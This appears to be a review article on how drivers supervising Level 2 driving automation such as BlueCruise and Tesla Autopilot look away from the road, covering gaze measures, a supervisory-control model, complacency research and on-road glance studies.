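# Visual Distraction in Drivers Supervising Level 2 Automated Driving

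## The driver's job under Level 2 automation, and how visual attention is measured

Level 2 automation, also called partial automation, refers to driver-assistance systems that steer a car and control its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for safety. Ford's BlueCruise and BMW's Highway Assistant are two examples. The driver must step in whenever the system cannot handle a situation, with or without a warning. People find this hard, and once the car steers itself, many look at a phone or a screen for longer and may notice a drift out of the lane or a stopped vehicle too late. Researchers use the term visual distraction for looking away from what safe driving requires and towards something else.

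### What the car does and what the driver still does

A Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering, which can also work separately. With ACC, the driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance. When the car's sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead, the system brakes or eases off the throttle to keep the gap, then accelerates back to the set speed when the path clears. For lane centering, a Ford Mustang Mach-E uses a camera at the top of the windscreen to detect the lane lines and steers continuously to stay near the middle of the lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes Ford's BlueCruise as a combination of these two functions under constant driver supervision. BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane to stay engaged.

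SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. In a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide moment-to-moment driving into six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response
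- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures

A Level 2 feature steers, accelerates and brakes on a sustained basis, and does only the detection needed for those controls. The driver is responsible for the rest of the driving, including watching for hazards such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a tyre in the lane, even if the car happens to brake for them. The driver is also responsible for supervising the feature and taking over immediately when it reaches a limit or fails.

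Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash appears imminent, and lane keeping assistance are not part of the levels of automation. SAE and ISO exclude them because they intervene only momentarily and don't change the driver's role.

The level depends on which feature is running, so one car can move between levels during a trip. A Mach-E on ACC alone is at Level 1 because the system controls speed while the driver steers, which is hard to do for long without looking up. Adding lane centering puts the car at Level 2 and removes this physical need to look at the road. The level describes the role the design gives the driver, not what the driver does in practice. Someone who watches a film under Level 2 automation is still the driver and is failing to supervise the system.

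At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under set conditions, including monitoring, and the person may attend to something else until the system issues a takeover request. The system then keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 2 driver has no such grace period. The steering support may stop the moment the camera loses the lane lines, and if the sensors miss an obstacle, the system gives no warning (a silent failure). In *Levels of Automation*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

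Few people have driven a Level 3 car. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which cost an extra €6,000, let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW withdrew it with the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, citing limited benefit and weak demand, and Mercedes-Benz had already backed away from its own version. China's industry ministry has approved the Arcfox Alpha S as one of two Level 3 models for trials in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, the motoring column 轮胎上的印迹 (2026) reports in *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布*.

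Level 2 systems can be hands-required or hands-free, and BlueCruise on the 2022 Mach-E offers both modes. The hands-required mode works on any type of road at set speeds up to 113 mph (182 km/h), and the car monitors both steering-wheel torque and the driver's gaze direction. The hands-free mode monitors only gaze direction and works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways. Above 80 mph (129 km/h), the system reverts to the hands-required mode. BMW's hands-free Highway Assistant works up to a similar speed, 130 km/h.

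Whether their hands are on or off the wheel, drivers must detect hazards, supervise the system and resume control without hesitation. In its technical specification *Road vehicles* (ISO/TS 5283-1, 2025), ISO prefers the term "hands-off" to "hands-free" because "free" may suggest that drivers are free to do something else with their hands.

Level 2 systems are widely used in 2026 and their use is growing, though the available figures measure it only roughly. BMW owners had driven about 200 million kilometres hands-free by June (Padeanu, 2026, *The Ultimate Self-Driving Machine*), and BMW is extending the system to 21 countries by the end of the year (Boeriu, 2026, *BMW Hands-Free Driving Expands To 21 Countries And 360,000 Kilometers*). In China, the share of cars with navigation-guided assistance, on motorways and on city streets, has risen steadily since 2025, according to figures from the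 research firm GlobalData in Just Auto's *The L3 turning point* (2026). Because carmakers in Europe are retreating from Level 3, supervised driving is likely to remain the usual form of automated driving for some years.

### Kinds of distraction, and driver readiness

Answering a text message distracts a driver in three ways. Reading the message takes the driver's eyes off the road (visual distraction), and typing takes a hand off the wheel (manual distraction). Working out a reply is cognitive distraction, which can continue after the driver looks back at the road. Under Level 2 automation, manual distraction matters less while the car steers, at least until the driver needs the wheel again, but a driver looking at a screen still cannot see a stopped lorry.

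Drowsiness, unlike visual distraction, is a loss of alertness, and a drowsy driver may face straight ahead throughout. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) treats drowsiness, mental workload and distraction as separate driver states, each with its own indicators, such as blink rate for drowsiness. A system that detects one state may not detect another. The NTSB notes, for example, that Ford built the Mach-E's monitoring camera to detect only distraction, and it does not detect drowsiness or impairment.

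Halin and colleagues also point out that automation makes inattention harder to detect from the car's movement. In an ordinary car, uneven speed or poor lane position can reveal that a driver is inattentive. When engaged, ACC controls speed and lane centering controls lane position, so the car can stay steady even when the driver isn't looking at the road. Researchers therefore have to measure the driver directly, and gaze is the most obvious thing to measure.

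Gaze is only part of what a supervising driver needs. ISO uses a broader concept, driver readiness, which it defines as the driver's current ability to safely assume parts or all of the driving task while using automation. Readiness has three parts. Availability means the driver is receptive, alert and physically positioned to act. Engagement is how far the driver is doing the remaining work, such as scanning for hazards. Intention to intervene concerns the decision to act. Drowsiness mainly reduces availability, while visual distraction mainly reduces engagement. A driver who watches the road closely and sees an obstacle but waits for the car to brake lacks the intention to intervene, which eye-movement records would not show.

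ISO/TS 5283-1 sets no technical requirements. It gives carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary, and leaves open how much readiness is enough.

### Measures of gaze and of danger

Sharp vision comes from the fovea, a part of the retina that covers only about 2 degrees of the visual field. The eyes therefore jump from point to point (saccades) and rest briefly at each one (fixations). In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of 175 behavioural studies, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) found that researchers set the minimum length of a fixation at values from 50 to 333 milliseconds, often without giving a reason, so two laboratories could extract different fixations from the same recording.

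Studies of distraction mostly use a coarser unit, the glance: one unbroken period of looking at a single area, such as the road ahead or the centre screen. Under the standard ISO 15007, a glance begins when the gaze starts to move towards an area and ends when it starts to move away, so it includes the travel time in. Some researchers add up only the fixations, which makes every glance look shorter than it was. From a list of glances away from the road, with durations d₁ to dₙ in seconds, come the usual measures:

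- Mean glance duration is (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.
- Maximum glance duration is the largest single value in the list.
- Total eyes-off-road time is the sum d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ over a stated period, for example one minute or the time needed to enter an address.
- Percentage of gaze on the road centre is the time spent looking at a central region of the forward view, divided by the total time, times 100.

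Results depend on how a study defines "road". Some researchers count the whole windscreen, while others count only the part in front of the driver. A simple on-road/off-road split also groups mirror checks, which safe driving requires, with looks at a phone. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that few studies correct for this.

A common way to define the road centre is to find the point where the driver's gaze falls most often and draw a circle around it with a radius of 6 to 10 degrees. With an 8-degree radius, the circle extends about 7 metres to each side at a distance of 50 metres, enough to include the neighbouring lanes. The method assumes that the driver mostly looks ahead. If the driver looked at a screen for most of the sampling period, the calculated road centre would shift down towards the screen.

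Gaze measures say how long a driver looked away, but the danger depends on what the car was doing meanwhile. Two further measures express that in seconds. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

TTC = distance / (own speed − speed of the object ahead)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 120 metres away has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The measure does not apply if the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed or faster, because the gap is not closing. Time to line crossing is the time until a wheel or the car's side reaches the lane line if the car continues on its present path. On a straight road, with a steady drift, it is the remaining sideways distance divided by the sideways speed. If a wheel is 0.6 metres from the line and the car is drifting towards it at 0.3 metres per second,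 the wheel reaches the line in 2 seconds.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of gaze measure matters. Two drivers each supervise a Level 2 system for 30 seconds and look away six times.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road glances, in order (s) | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 4.0, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Total eyes-off-road time (s) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean glance duration (s) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
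| Maximum glance duration (s) | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The totals and means are identical, but at 30 metres per second driver A covers 36 metres during the longest glance and driver B covers 120. If each longest glance begins when a stationary vehicle is 4 seconds away, driver A looks up with 2.8 seconds left and driver B looks up at the moment of impact. A two-second limit on any single glance, a common rule of thumb, would flag only driver B. The alert timer on the 2022 Mach-E, which starts its warnings after 5 seconds of continuous looking away, would flag neither. The maximum glance duration also does not reflect how often a driver looks away or how briefly the eyes return to the road in between.

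### How researchers record gaze

The oldest method still in wide use is to film the driver's face and have people label each video frame with a category such as road ahead, mirror, phone or eyes closed. It suits naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday trips over weeks or months, because ordinary cameras are cheap and drivers soon ignore them. However, the labels are coarse. The eyes move only slightly between the road and the speedometer, and trained coders typically agree about 90 per cent of the time. Some cameras take only ten frames a second, which misses many short fixations and, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos note, biases the record towards longer glances. Glare and sunglasses also spoil some footage. In one study Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite, glare alone made over a quarter of the data unsuitable for coding.

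Head-mounted trackers, worn like glasses, give much finer data. They take up to 120 samples a second and, in good conditions, locate the gaze to within half a degree. But they need calibration, and the driver has to wear them, which makes them a poor choice for months of ordinary driving. Their accuracy also falls in dim light and when the eyes turn more than about 15 degrees. The angle limit is a serious weakness for studying distraction, because a phone in the lap or a low centre screen lies well outside that range.

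Remote trackers use one or more cameras on the dashboard or steering column, and software that estimates gaze direction from images of the face and eyes. Driver monitoring systems in production cars work on the same principle. The driver wears nothing, but the error is larger, as much as 1 degree even in good conditions, and a hand, a baseball cap, facial hair or low sun can prevent or distort the estimate. In a field test of one distraction-detection algorithm, the data were good enough for only 77 per cent of the distance driven. Even when gaze direction is measured correctly, it may not show what the driver is looking at. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in the same line of sight.

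Eye trackers do not record what a driver notices. People can look straight at an object and fail to register it, and they also take in a good deal through peripheral vision. Experienced drivers can stay in their lane using peripheral vision alone, though they respond slowly when a vehicle ahead brakes. Time spent looking away from the road is therefore an imperfect measure of inattention and can understate or overstate it.

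Where drivers are tested matters as much as the equipment. Only about a third of the studies in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review took place on real roads. The rest used simulators, where researchers can safely stage the same hazard for every participant. It is doubtful whether people look around a simulated road as they would a real one. One comparison found that drivers' gaze at intersections was closely matched in the two settings, but only when the driving was at least moderately demanding. Supervising a Level 2 system on a quiet motorway demands very little, so glance durations measured in a simulator may not hold on the road, even where differences between groups of drivers do.

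## Why drivers look away more when the car steers itself

### Lost steering feedback

Steering by hand keeps a driver's eyes on the road because the car drifts when the driver stops correcting it. At 30 metres per second, a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of its lane can have a wheel on the lane line in little more than 2 seconds. A driver who looks up from a phone at that moment sees the error and has a reason to make the next glance at the phone shorter.

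In *Getting back into the loop*, Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) describe driving as nested control loops. Choosing a route is the slowest loop, and putting together manoeuvres such as lane changes is faster. Steering is the fastest: the driver looks at the road one to two seconds ahead, turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects. Drivers can occasionally look away for one to two seconds without steering much worse, but not for minutes.

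Lane centering steers the car without the driver's help. Someone who looks away for five seconds usually finds the car still in the middle of its lane, so nothing in the car's movement discourages a longer glance next time. The remaining hazards, such as a stopped vehicle or a camera that loses the lane lines, are too rare to serve as regular reminders to watch the road.

If lost steering feedback matters, automatic steering should change drivers' behaviour more than automatic speed control does. *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1997 simulator experiment by Young and Stanton that is consistent with this. Drivers' workload with adaptive cruise control did not differ from that in manual driving, but it was lower with automatic steering and lowest with both systems together. However, the simulator did not move, and steering takes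 more effort without the feeling of motion, so the experiment may have overstated how much automatic steering reduces workload.

Carsten and colleagues had each participant make three drives of about 45 minutes on a calm motorway in a moving simulator: one without assistance, one with either ACC or automatic steering, and one with both. Participants could read a magazine, watch a DVD, do a puzzle or eat. They did these things more with each step in automation, and attention to the road differed substantially between the ACC group and the automatic-steering group. Because the drives always came in the same order, boredom and familiarity may explain part of the increase. They are less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, which had driven for equally long.

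Drivers also lose some of their feel for the car while it steers itself. Mole and colleagues describe an experiment with real cars in which researchers made the steering more sensitive. Drivers who took back the wheel turned it too far at first and needed up to ten lane changes to steer as smoothly as before.

### A model of when a glance ends

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) presents a computer simulation of a driver who looks back and forth between the road and a screen in the car. One program drives, another searches for an item on the screen, and a third, the "supervisor", selects which of these two tasks gets the driver's gaze. All three learned by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

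The driving and search programs each learn a value function, an estimate of all the reward still to come if the program makes the best choices from now on:

V\*(s) = max over a of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action such as a small turn of the wheel, and s′ is the situation that follows. R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all situations that might follow, weighted by their probability P(s′ | s, a). The value of a situation is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next when the best available action is taken.

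The driving program scores zero while the car stays on the road at about the right speed. It loses one point for each tenth of a second off the road, and further points for driving too fast or too slowly. The search program loses one point for each second it spends taking in items, and gains points when it completes the search. Driving points count five times as much as search points in the joint score.

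During a glance at the screen, the simulated driver cannot see the car's position and has to estimate it from the last known position, speed and heading. The estimate gets worse because the steering is slightly noisy and the driver's sense of time is imperfect. If u is the uncertainty about position, p the steering noise and q the timing error, then every tenth of a second:

u²(next) = u²(now) + p² + q²

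As the uncertainty u grows, the car is more likely to be near or beyond the edge of the road, so the value of the driving task falls, and it falls faster at higher speeds. The driving program learned this link during training, when Jokinen and colleagues blocked its view of the road at random for periods of 0.2 to 5 seconds. Moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds in each direction. Some uncertainty remains after one look back at the road because each observation of the car's position is slightly inaccurate.

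The supervisor receives only the two values and the current gaze direction. It learns to return gaze to the road when that has a higher expected joint score than keeping it on the screen.

Suppose, for illustration, that looking at the screen a moment longer earns the driver 0.5 points, and that drifting off the road loses 10 points (five points per tenth of a second, for two tenths of a second). Looking longer is then worthwhile as long as the risk of drifting off is below 5 per cent. If that risk reaches 5 per cent after 1.5 seconds with manual steering and after 4 seconds with lane centering, the driver looks away for 1.5 seconds in the first case and 4 seconds in the second, accepting the same risk in both.

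Lane centering changes P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next situation, but not the form of the value function or the growth of uncertainty. The system steers back when the car nears the edge of the lane, so an unseen drift is less likely to end off the road. The value of driving therefore falls more slowly while the driver looks away, and the driver waits longer before looking back at the road. Jokinen and colleagues interpret this learned tolerance of uncertainty as the driver's trust in the automation. At the lower speed they examined, the predicted value was slightly higher when lane centering drove alone than when the simulated driver, whose vision was imperfect, intervened.

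Jokinen and colleagues compared the model with two sets of data. The first came from a driving simulator in which people drove at 60 or 120 km/h while searching a screen of six or nine items for a target that was either present or absent. None of these eight conditions tested lane centering. They used these data to set the model's noise levels, so the close fit is partly a result of tuning.

The second data set was recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles between February 2022 and February 2023. It contained 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use, with a median length of 11.38 seconds, from 7,511 trips. Jokinen and colleagues did not retune the model for these data. In the table, R² shows how closely the predictions and measurements rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of the prediction error.

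| Data | Measure | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Mean glance duration | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simulator | Sideways offset of the car | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Simulator | Glances per task | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Simulator | Time to complete the task | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Road | Mean glance duration | 0.97 | 1.7 |

In real driving, as in the model, glances were longer with lane centering and shorter at higher speeds. But the R² of 0.97 appears to have been calculated from only six averages, one for each of three speed ranges with and without lane centering. This R² shows that the model reproduces the pattern, but not that it predicts the durations accurately. If the error of 1.7 is in seconds, it is as long as many glances.

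The model also exaggerates the effect of lane centering, predicting glances that are too long with the system on and too short with it off. Jokinen and colleagues suggest that this is because real roads have traffic and pedestrians, which the simulation lacks. Traffic could explain why drivers with lane centering looked away for less time than predicted, but it is hard to see why it would make drivers who steer by hand look away for longer. The road data cannot isolate the effect of lane centering, because ACC was also on whenever lane centering was.

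The model's most important limit is that it counts only some risks. The simulated driver loses points for leaving the road or driving at the wrong speed, but there is no stopped lorry to hit, and the lane centering never switches itself off. A glance that is optimal in the model can therefore be dangerous on a motorway. Jokinen and colleagues make clear that "optimal" describes how people adapt once they have chosen to do a secondary task, and does not mean that doing it is safe.

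### Where people look when they are not steering

The model treats gaze as either on the road or on the screen, but other researchers have studied where on the road people look. *Can gaze control steering?* (Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2023) describes how people who are steering make "guiding fixations", looking at places one to three seconds ahead that they want to pass through. Between these, they occasionally look further along the road, which probably helps them plan. In bends, drivers move their eyes about 0.8 seconds before they turn the wheel. Automatic steering breaks this link because drivers no longer use what they see to steer.

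Mars and Navarro (2012), in *Where We Look When We Drive*, tested 17 people on a winding road in a simulator and measured how often they looked near the tangent point, the place on the inside of a bend where the edge line seems to reverse direction. When people steered, 72.2 per cent of their gaze fell within 5 degrees of this point. When the car steered, this fell to 67.5 per cent, and people looked more often towards the end of the bend. The change was small, but participants had good reason to keep watching, because they had to hold the wheel and obstacles appeared without warning in four of the eight laps.

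*Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends* (Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger shift among 18 simulator drivers. The share of gaze directed beyond the guiding area rose from 8.4 per cent with manual steering to 17.7 per cent with automatic steering on the approach to a bend, and from 4.5 to 32.3 per cent in the bend itself. In 20 of the 324 bends under automation, drivers looked only far ahead during the analysed part of the turn. The researchers had told participants that they might have to take over, but this never happened.

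In both experiments, automation changed the car's path as well as the driver's task, so people also saw a slightly different scene. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2021) removed this difference by replaying participants' own earlier drives to them as automated driving. On average, the 12 participants looked 2.0 seconds ahead when they steered, 2.17 seconds ahead during the replays, and 2.22 seconds ahead when the car followed a prerecorded path that was not their own. During automated driving, they also followed each point on the road for slightly less time, but the overall pattern of gaze barely changed.

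The small effect may be partly due to the test conditions. Participants drove round a simple oval at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), and each automated stretch lasted about 20 seconds, so they had little reason to look far ahead and little time to become bored. Schnebelen and colleagues used a less predictable road, where looking far ahead was more useful.

A longer drive gave a different result. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021) had 12 people drive on a simulated motorway for 17 minutes in each mode, with no secondary task. The share of gaze on the road centre fell from 67 per cent in manual driving to 41 per cent under automation. Participants looked more at the rest of the scene, including the mirrors, dashboard and sides, but the increase was not statistically reliable for any single area. The researchers had described the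 system as Level 3 and promised participants at least 8 seconds' warning before a takeover. Gaze on the road centre may therefore have fallen partly because participants were allowed to stop watching the road, which Level 2 drivers are not.

These results suggest that automated steering lets drivers look away from the near road but does not by itself make them look at a phone. When people had to stay ready and had nothing else to do, they still looked mostly at the road. The much longer off-road glances that worry safety researchers need a further cause, such as an appealing secondary task or a belief that watching the road is unnecessary.

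Looking further ahead does not make up for being out of practice at steering. In *Obstacle avoidance under automated steering*, a simulator study with 18 participants, drivers had to steer round obstacles that the automatic steering could not detect. They looked further ahead than in manual driving but avoided unexpected obstacles less effectively. *Highly automated driving* (2025) provides indirect support for the idea that drivers need to coordinate their eyes and hands again when they take over. People with better hand-eye coordination took over more successfully, while more complex visual attention skills made no significant difference.

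### Vigilance and complacency

Drivers may also look away because it is hard to keep watching when almost nothing happens. People get worse at detecting events during a long, monotonous watch, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Drivers can become complacent too, meaning that they check too little on automation that usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the classic experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while automation watched for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

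After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. People seem to have moved their attention from a predictable system to tasks that required it, a pattern that boredom alone cannot easily explain.

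The parallel with Level 2 automation is close in some respects, since lane centering behaves much the same from one minute to the next and a phone competes for the driver's attention. Experience may not solve the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

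Other differences make it unwise to apply the numbers to driving. Participants in the flight simulation had to do the competing tasks, whereas a driver chooses to pick up a phone. Failures also had to recur within each session for the researchers to measure detection, while a driver may go months without a serious one, which could make complacency worse on the road. But missing a malfunction in the simulation put nobody in danger, and fear of a crash may keep some drivers watching. The main result also concerned detection, so it does not show where participants were looking.

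People monitored well when they had no other task, but each session lasted only 30 minutes, much less than many motorway journeys. Schnebelen and colleagues (2019) cite two driving studies in which drivers reacted more slowly the longer automated driving went on. Putting the phone away removes a competing task, but supervising a Level 2 system is still monotonous.

### Sensible adaptation or overreliance

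A driver who no longer steers needs less information from the road just ahead, so some change in gaze is expected, and looking away more is not always a mistake. Carsten and colleagues point out that drivers may feel justified in doing something else, since otherwise the automation offers them little benefit. In the Mercedes data, glances were shorter at higher speeds, which also suggests that drivers adjust to the demands of driving.

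How much drivers can reasonably look away depends on who is responsible for watching the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people on public roads in a car they presented as fully responsible for driving. Participants looked at the road less and made longer single glances away than in manual driving. That was reasonable because watching was no longer their job. Under Level 2 automation, the same behaviour would leave nobody watching for hazards the system misses.

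Looking away from the road can also be part of supervising the system. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tested 34 people in a Level 3 simulator and gave them no secondary tasks. In automated mode, participants looked for long periods at a display that showed upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

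Adaptation and overreliance both lengthen drivers' glances away from the road, so average glance duration cannot distinguish them. A better test is whether glances become shorter where the driver is likely to have to intervene. A well-adapted driver should look up more often near roadworks, faded lane lines or the end of a queue, before any alert sounds, while an overreliant driver will look away for as long there as on an empty road. After the system misses a hazard, a well-adapted driver's glances should also become shorter in similar situations and stay shorter, even after many trips without trouble.

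Gaze during manual driving could provide a baseline. Mole and colleagues (2021) propose that a driver who only monitors the car should look at the road much as a driver who steers does, so a large departure from that pattern suggests that something else has taken the driver's attention. They tested this only on a simple oval track. A departure also does not show whether the cause is harmful, since the driver may only be checking a mirror.

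Experience can lead even a careful driver to overestimate the system's reliability. Suppose a car has braked correctly for slower traffic 300 times in a row. If each occasion is independent and equally risky, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 100, because a system that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of producing it. Stationary vehicles may also be harder for the system to detect than slower traffic, and the driver may have met very few of them. Glances away from the road that have been short enough so far can therefore be much too long when the first serious failure occurs.

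## What on-road studies find about glances and phone use under Level 2

Cameras and sensors in everyday traffic can show whether drivers who supervise Level 2 automation look away more than drivers who steer. Summaries of this research often merge three results: drivers do more secondary tasks, they make longer single glances away from the road, and they spend a larger share of their time looking away. Each can occur without the others. For example, a driver who reads a text message in one long glance instead of four short ones does no more texting and may spend no more total time looking away, but goes much longer without seeing the road.

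An increase in total eyes-off-road time can come from more glances, longer glances or both.

### Time spent looking away

Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, studied 12 Tesla owners around Washington, DC, on roads with junctions and driveways. They analysed 771 thirty-second video clips. Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, was on in 439 clips and off in 332. They first counted every look away from the forward view as off-road. They then repeated the count, treating looks at the mirrors, side windows and instrument panel as part of driving.

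| Average per 30-second clip | Strict count, Autopilot on | Strict count, off | Lenient count, Autopilot on | Lenient count, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total eyes-off-road time (s) | 6.88 | 4.58 | 3.94 | 2.05 |
| Number of glances | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Mean glance duration (s) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Longest glance (s) | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 0.73 |

All eight differences were statistically reliable. On the strict count, owners looked away for 23 per cent of the time with Autopilot and 15 per cent without it, because their glances were 18 per cent more frequent and 29 per cent longer. The gap is about two seconds per clip on either count, so extra mirror checks cannot explain it.

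The effect may be larger on motorways. In 10-second clips of the same owners, using Autopilot on motorways added 0.95 seconds of looking at things unrelated to driving, but there were only 146 motorway clips. On the other roads, it added 0.30 seconds, which was not statistically reliable.

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found a much smaller change, with drivers spending slightly less of their time looking at the path ahead when driver assistance was on. They used eye trackers to record 17 drivers of Volvo V60s in western Sweden and analysed 163 hours on straight roads above 60 km/h. However, these cars combined ACC with a lane keeping aid, which pushes the car back only when it nears a lane line. Drivers still had to steer, so this was not Level 2 automation as SAE and ISO define it. The study also mostly compared different people,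 since eight drivers supplied the manual data and twelve the assisted data, with only three in both groups.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) avoids that problem by comparing drivers' glances before and after they switched Autopilot off. It covers 290 non-emergency occasions on motorways. Before switching Autopilot off, drivers looked less at the road and more at areas unrelated to driving than they did afterwards. They also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, and they did not compensate with longer looks ahead.

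The timing may exaggerate this contrast. Drivers often take back control to change lanes or leave the motorway, which requires extra attention to the road and mirrors. That could also explain why driving-related glances were less frequent under Autopilot here, while the time spent on them hardly differed in Anderson and colleagues' clips.

### A few very long glances

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed 10 people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy motorway. Overall, participants spent 74 per cent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 per cent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances, and the longest total time they looked away within a cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to make unusually long glances.

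Averages can hide such outliers because most glances are short and a few are very long. Morando, Victor and Dozza found that a lognormal distribution describes glances away from the path well, which means that the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The share of glances longer than 2 seconds is then:

P(duration > 2) = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − μ) / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of glance duration, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A modest change in the typical glance can produce many more long ones. If the median glance lasts 0.7 seconds and σ is 0.6, about 4 per cent of glances exceed 2 seconds. If the median rises by 20 per cent, to 0.84 seconds, that share nearly doubles, to 7 per cent. If durations also become more varied, with σ at 0.75, it reaches 12 per cent.

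In the Swedish Volvos, about 4 per cent of glances away from the path exceeded 2 seconds, with no reliable difference between assisted and manual driving. The Cars.com article *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* reports that 22 per cent of Tesla drivers' glances down or towards the centre screen exceeded 2 seconds under Autopilot, compared with 4 per cent in manual driving. The Swedish and Tesla percentages are not directly comparable because the Swedish one includes glances in every direction, such as quick mirror checks, while the Tesla one covers only the directions where phones and screens usually are.

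*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. Employees drove the cars for tests, transfers and leisure, and the study excluded sequences with a passenger on board. The mean glance at the touchscreen was 12 per cent longer with ACC alone than in manual driving, and 20 per cent longer with ACC and lane centering together.

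The odds that a sequence included a glance longer than 2 seconds were 2.7 times as high with ACC and 3.6 times as high with both systems. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability. For a typical trip, the fitted model implies that the probability of at least one such glance rose from about 28 per cent in manual driving to 59 per cent under Level 2 automation. A more detailed model, which also covers speed and bends, implies the following probabilities:

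| Chance of at least one screen glance over 2 s | Manual | ACC | ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Straight road, 50–100 km/h | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Straight road, over 100 km/h | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Bends, over 100 km/h | 9% | 26% | 65% |

Drivers rarely made long glances in fast bends when they steered by hand, but with lane centering they made them there at least as often as on straight roads. This fits the idea that having to steer brings drivers' eyes back to the road. On straight roads at higher speeds, though, ACC alone had about the same effect as ACC and lane centering together, so not having to steer cannot be the whole explanation. The figures for fast bends are also rough, since some conditions had only 30 to 50 sequences.

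### More tasks, or harder ones

Ebel and colleagues also looked at what drivers did on the touchscreen. The odds that a sequence involved the map were 2.3 times as high under Level 2 automation as in manual driving, and the odds that it involved a list were 1.6 times as high. The odds for ordinary buttons did not differ reliably. Because these odds only describe what drivers did once they were using the screen, they are evidence that drivers did more demanding tasks under Level 2, but not that they used the screen more often.

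Glances may have become longer partly because drivers chose different tasks, since reading a map takes longer than pressing a button. A longer sequence is also more likely to include at least one long glance, even if the typical glance stays the same.

Among the Tesla owners, Anderson and colleagues counted 185 secondary tasks in the 439 clips with Autopilot (0.42 per clip) and 132 in the 332 clips without it (0.40 per clip). The difference was not statistically significant, so although owners looked away for longer with Autopilot, they did not clearly do more tasks. But the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful increase, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15 per cent lower odds of a task with Autopilot to 55 per cent higher.

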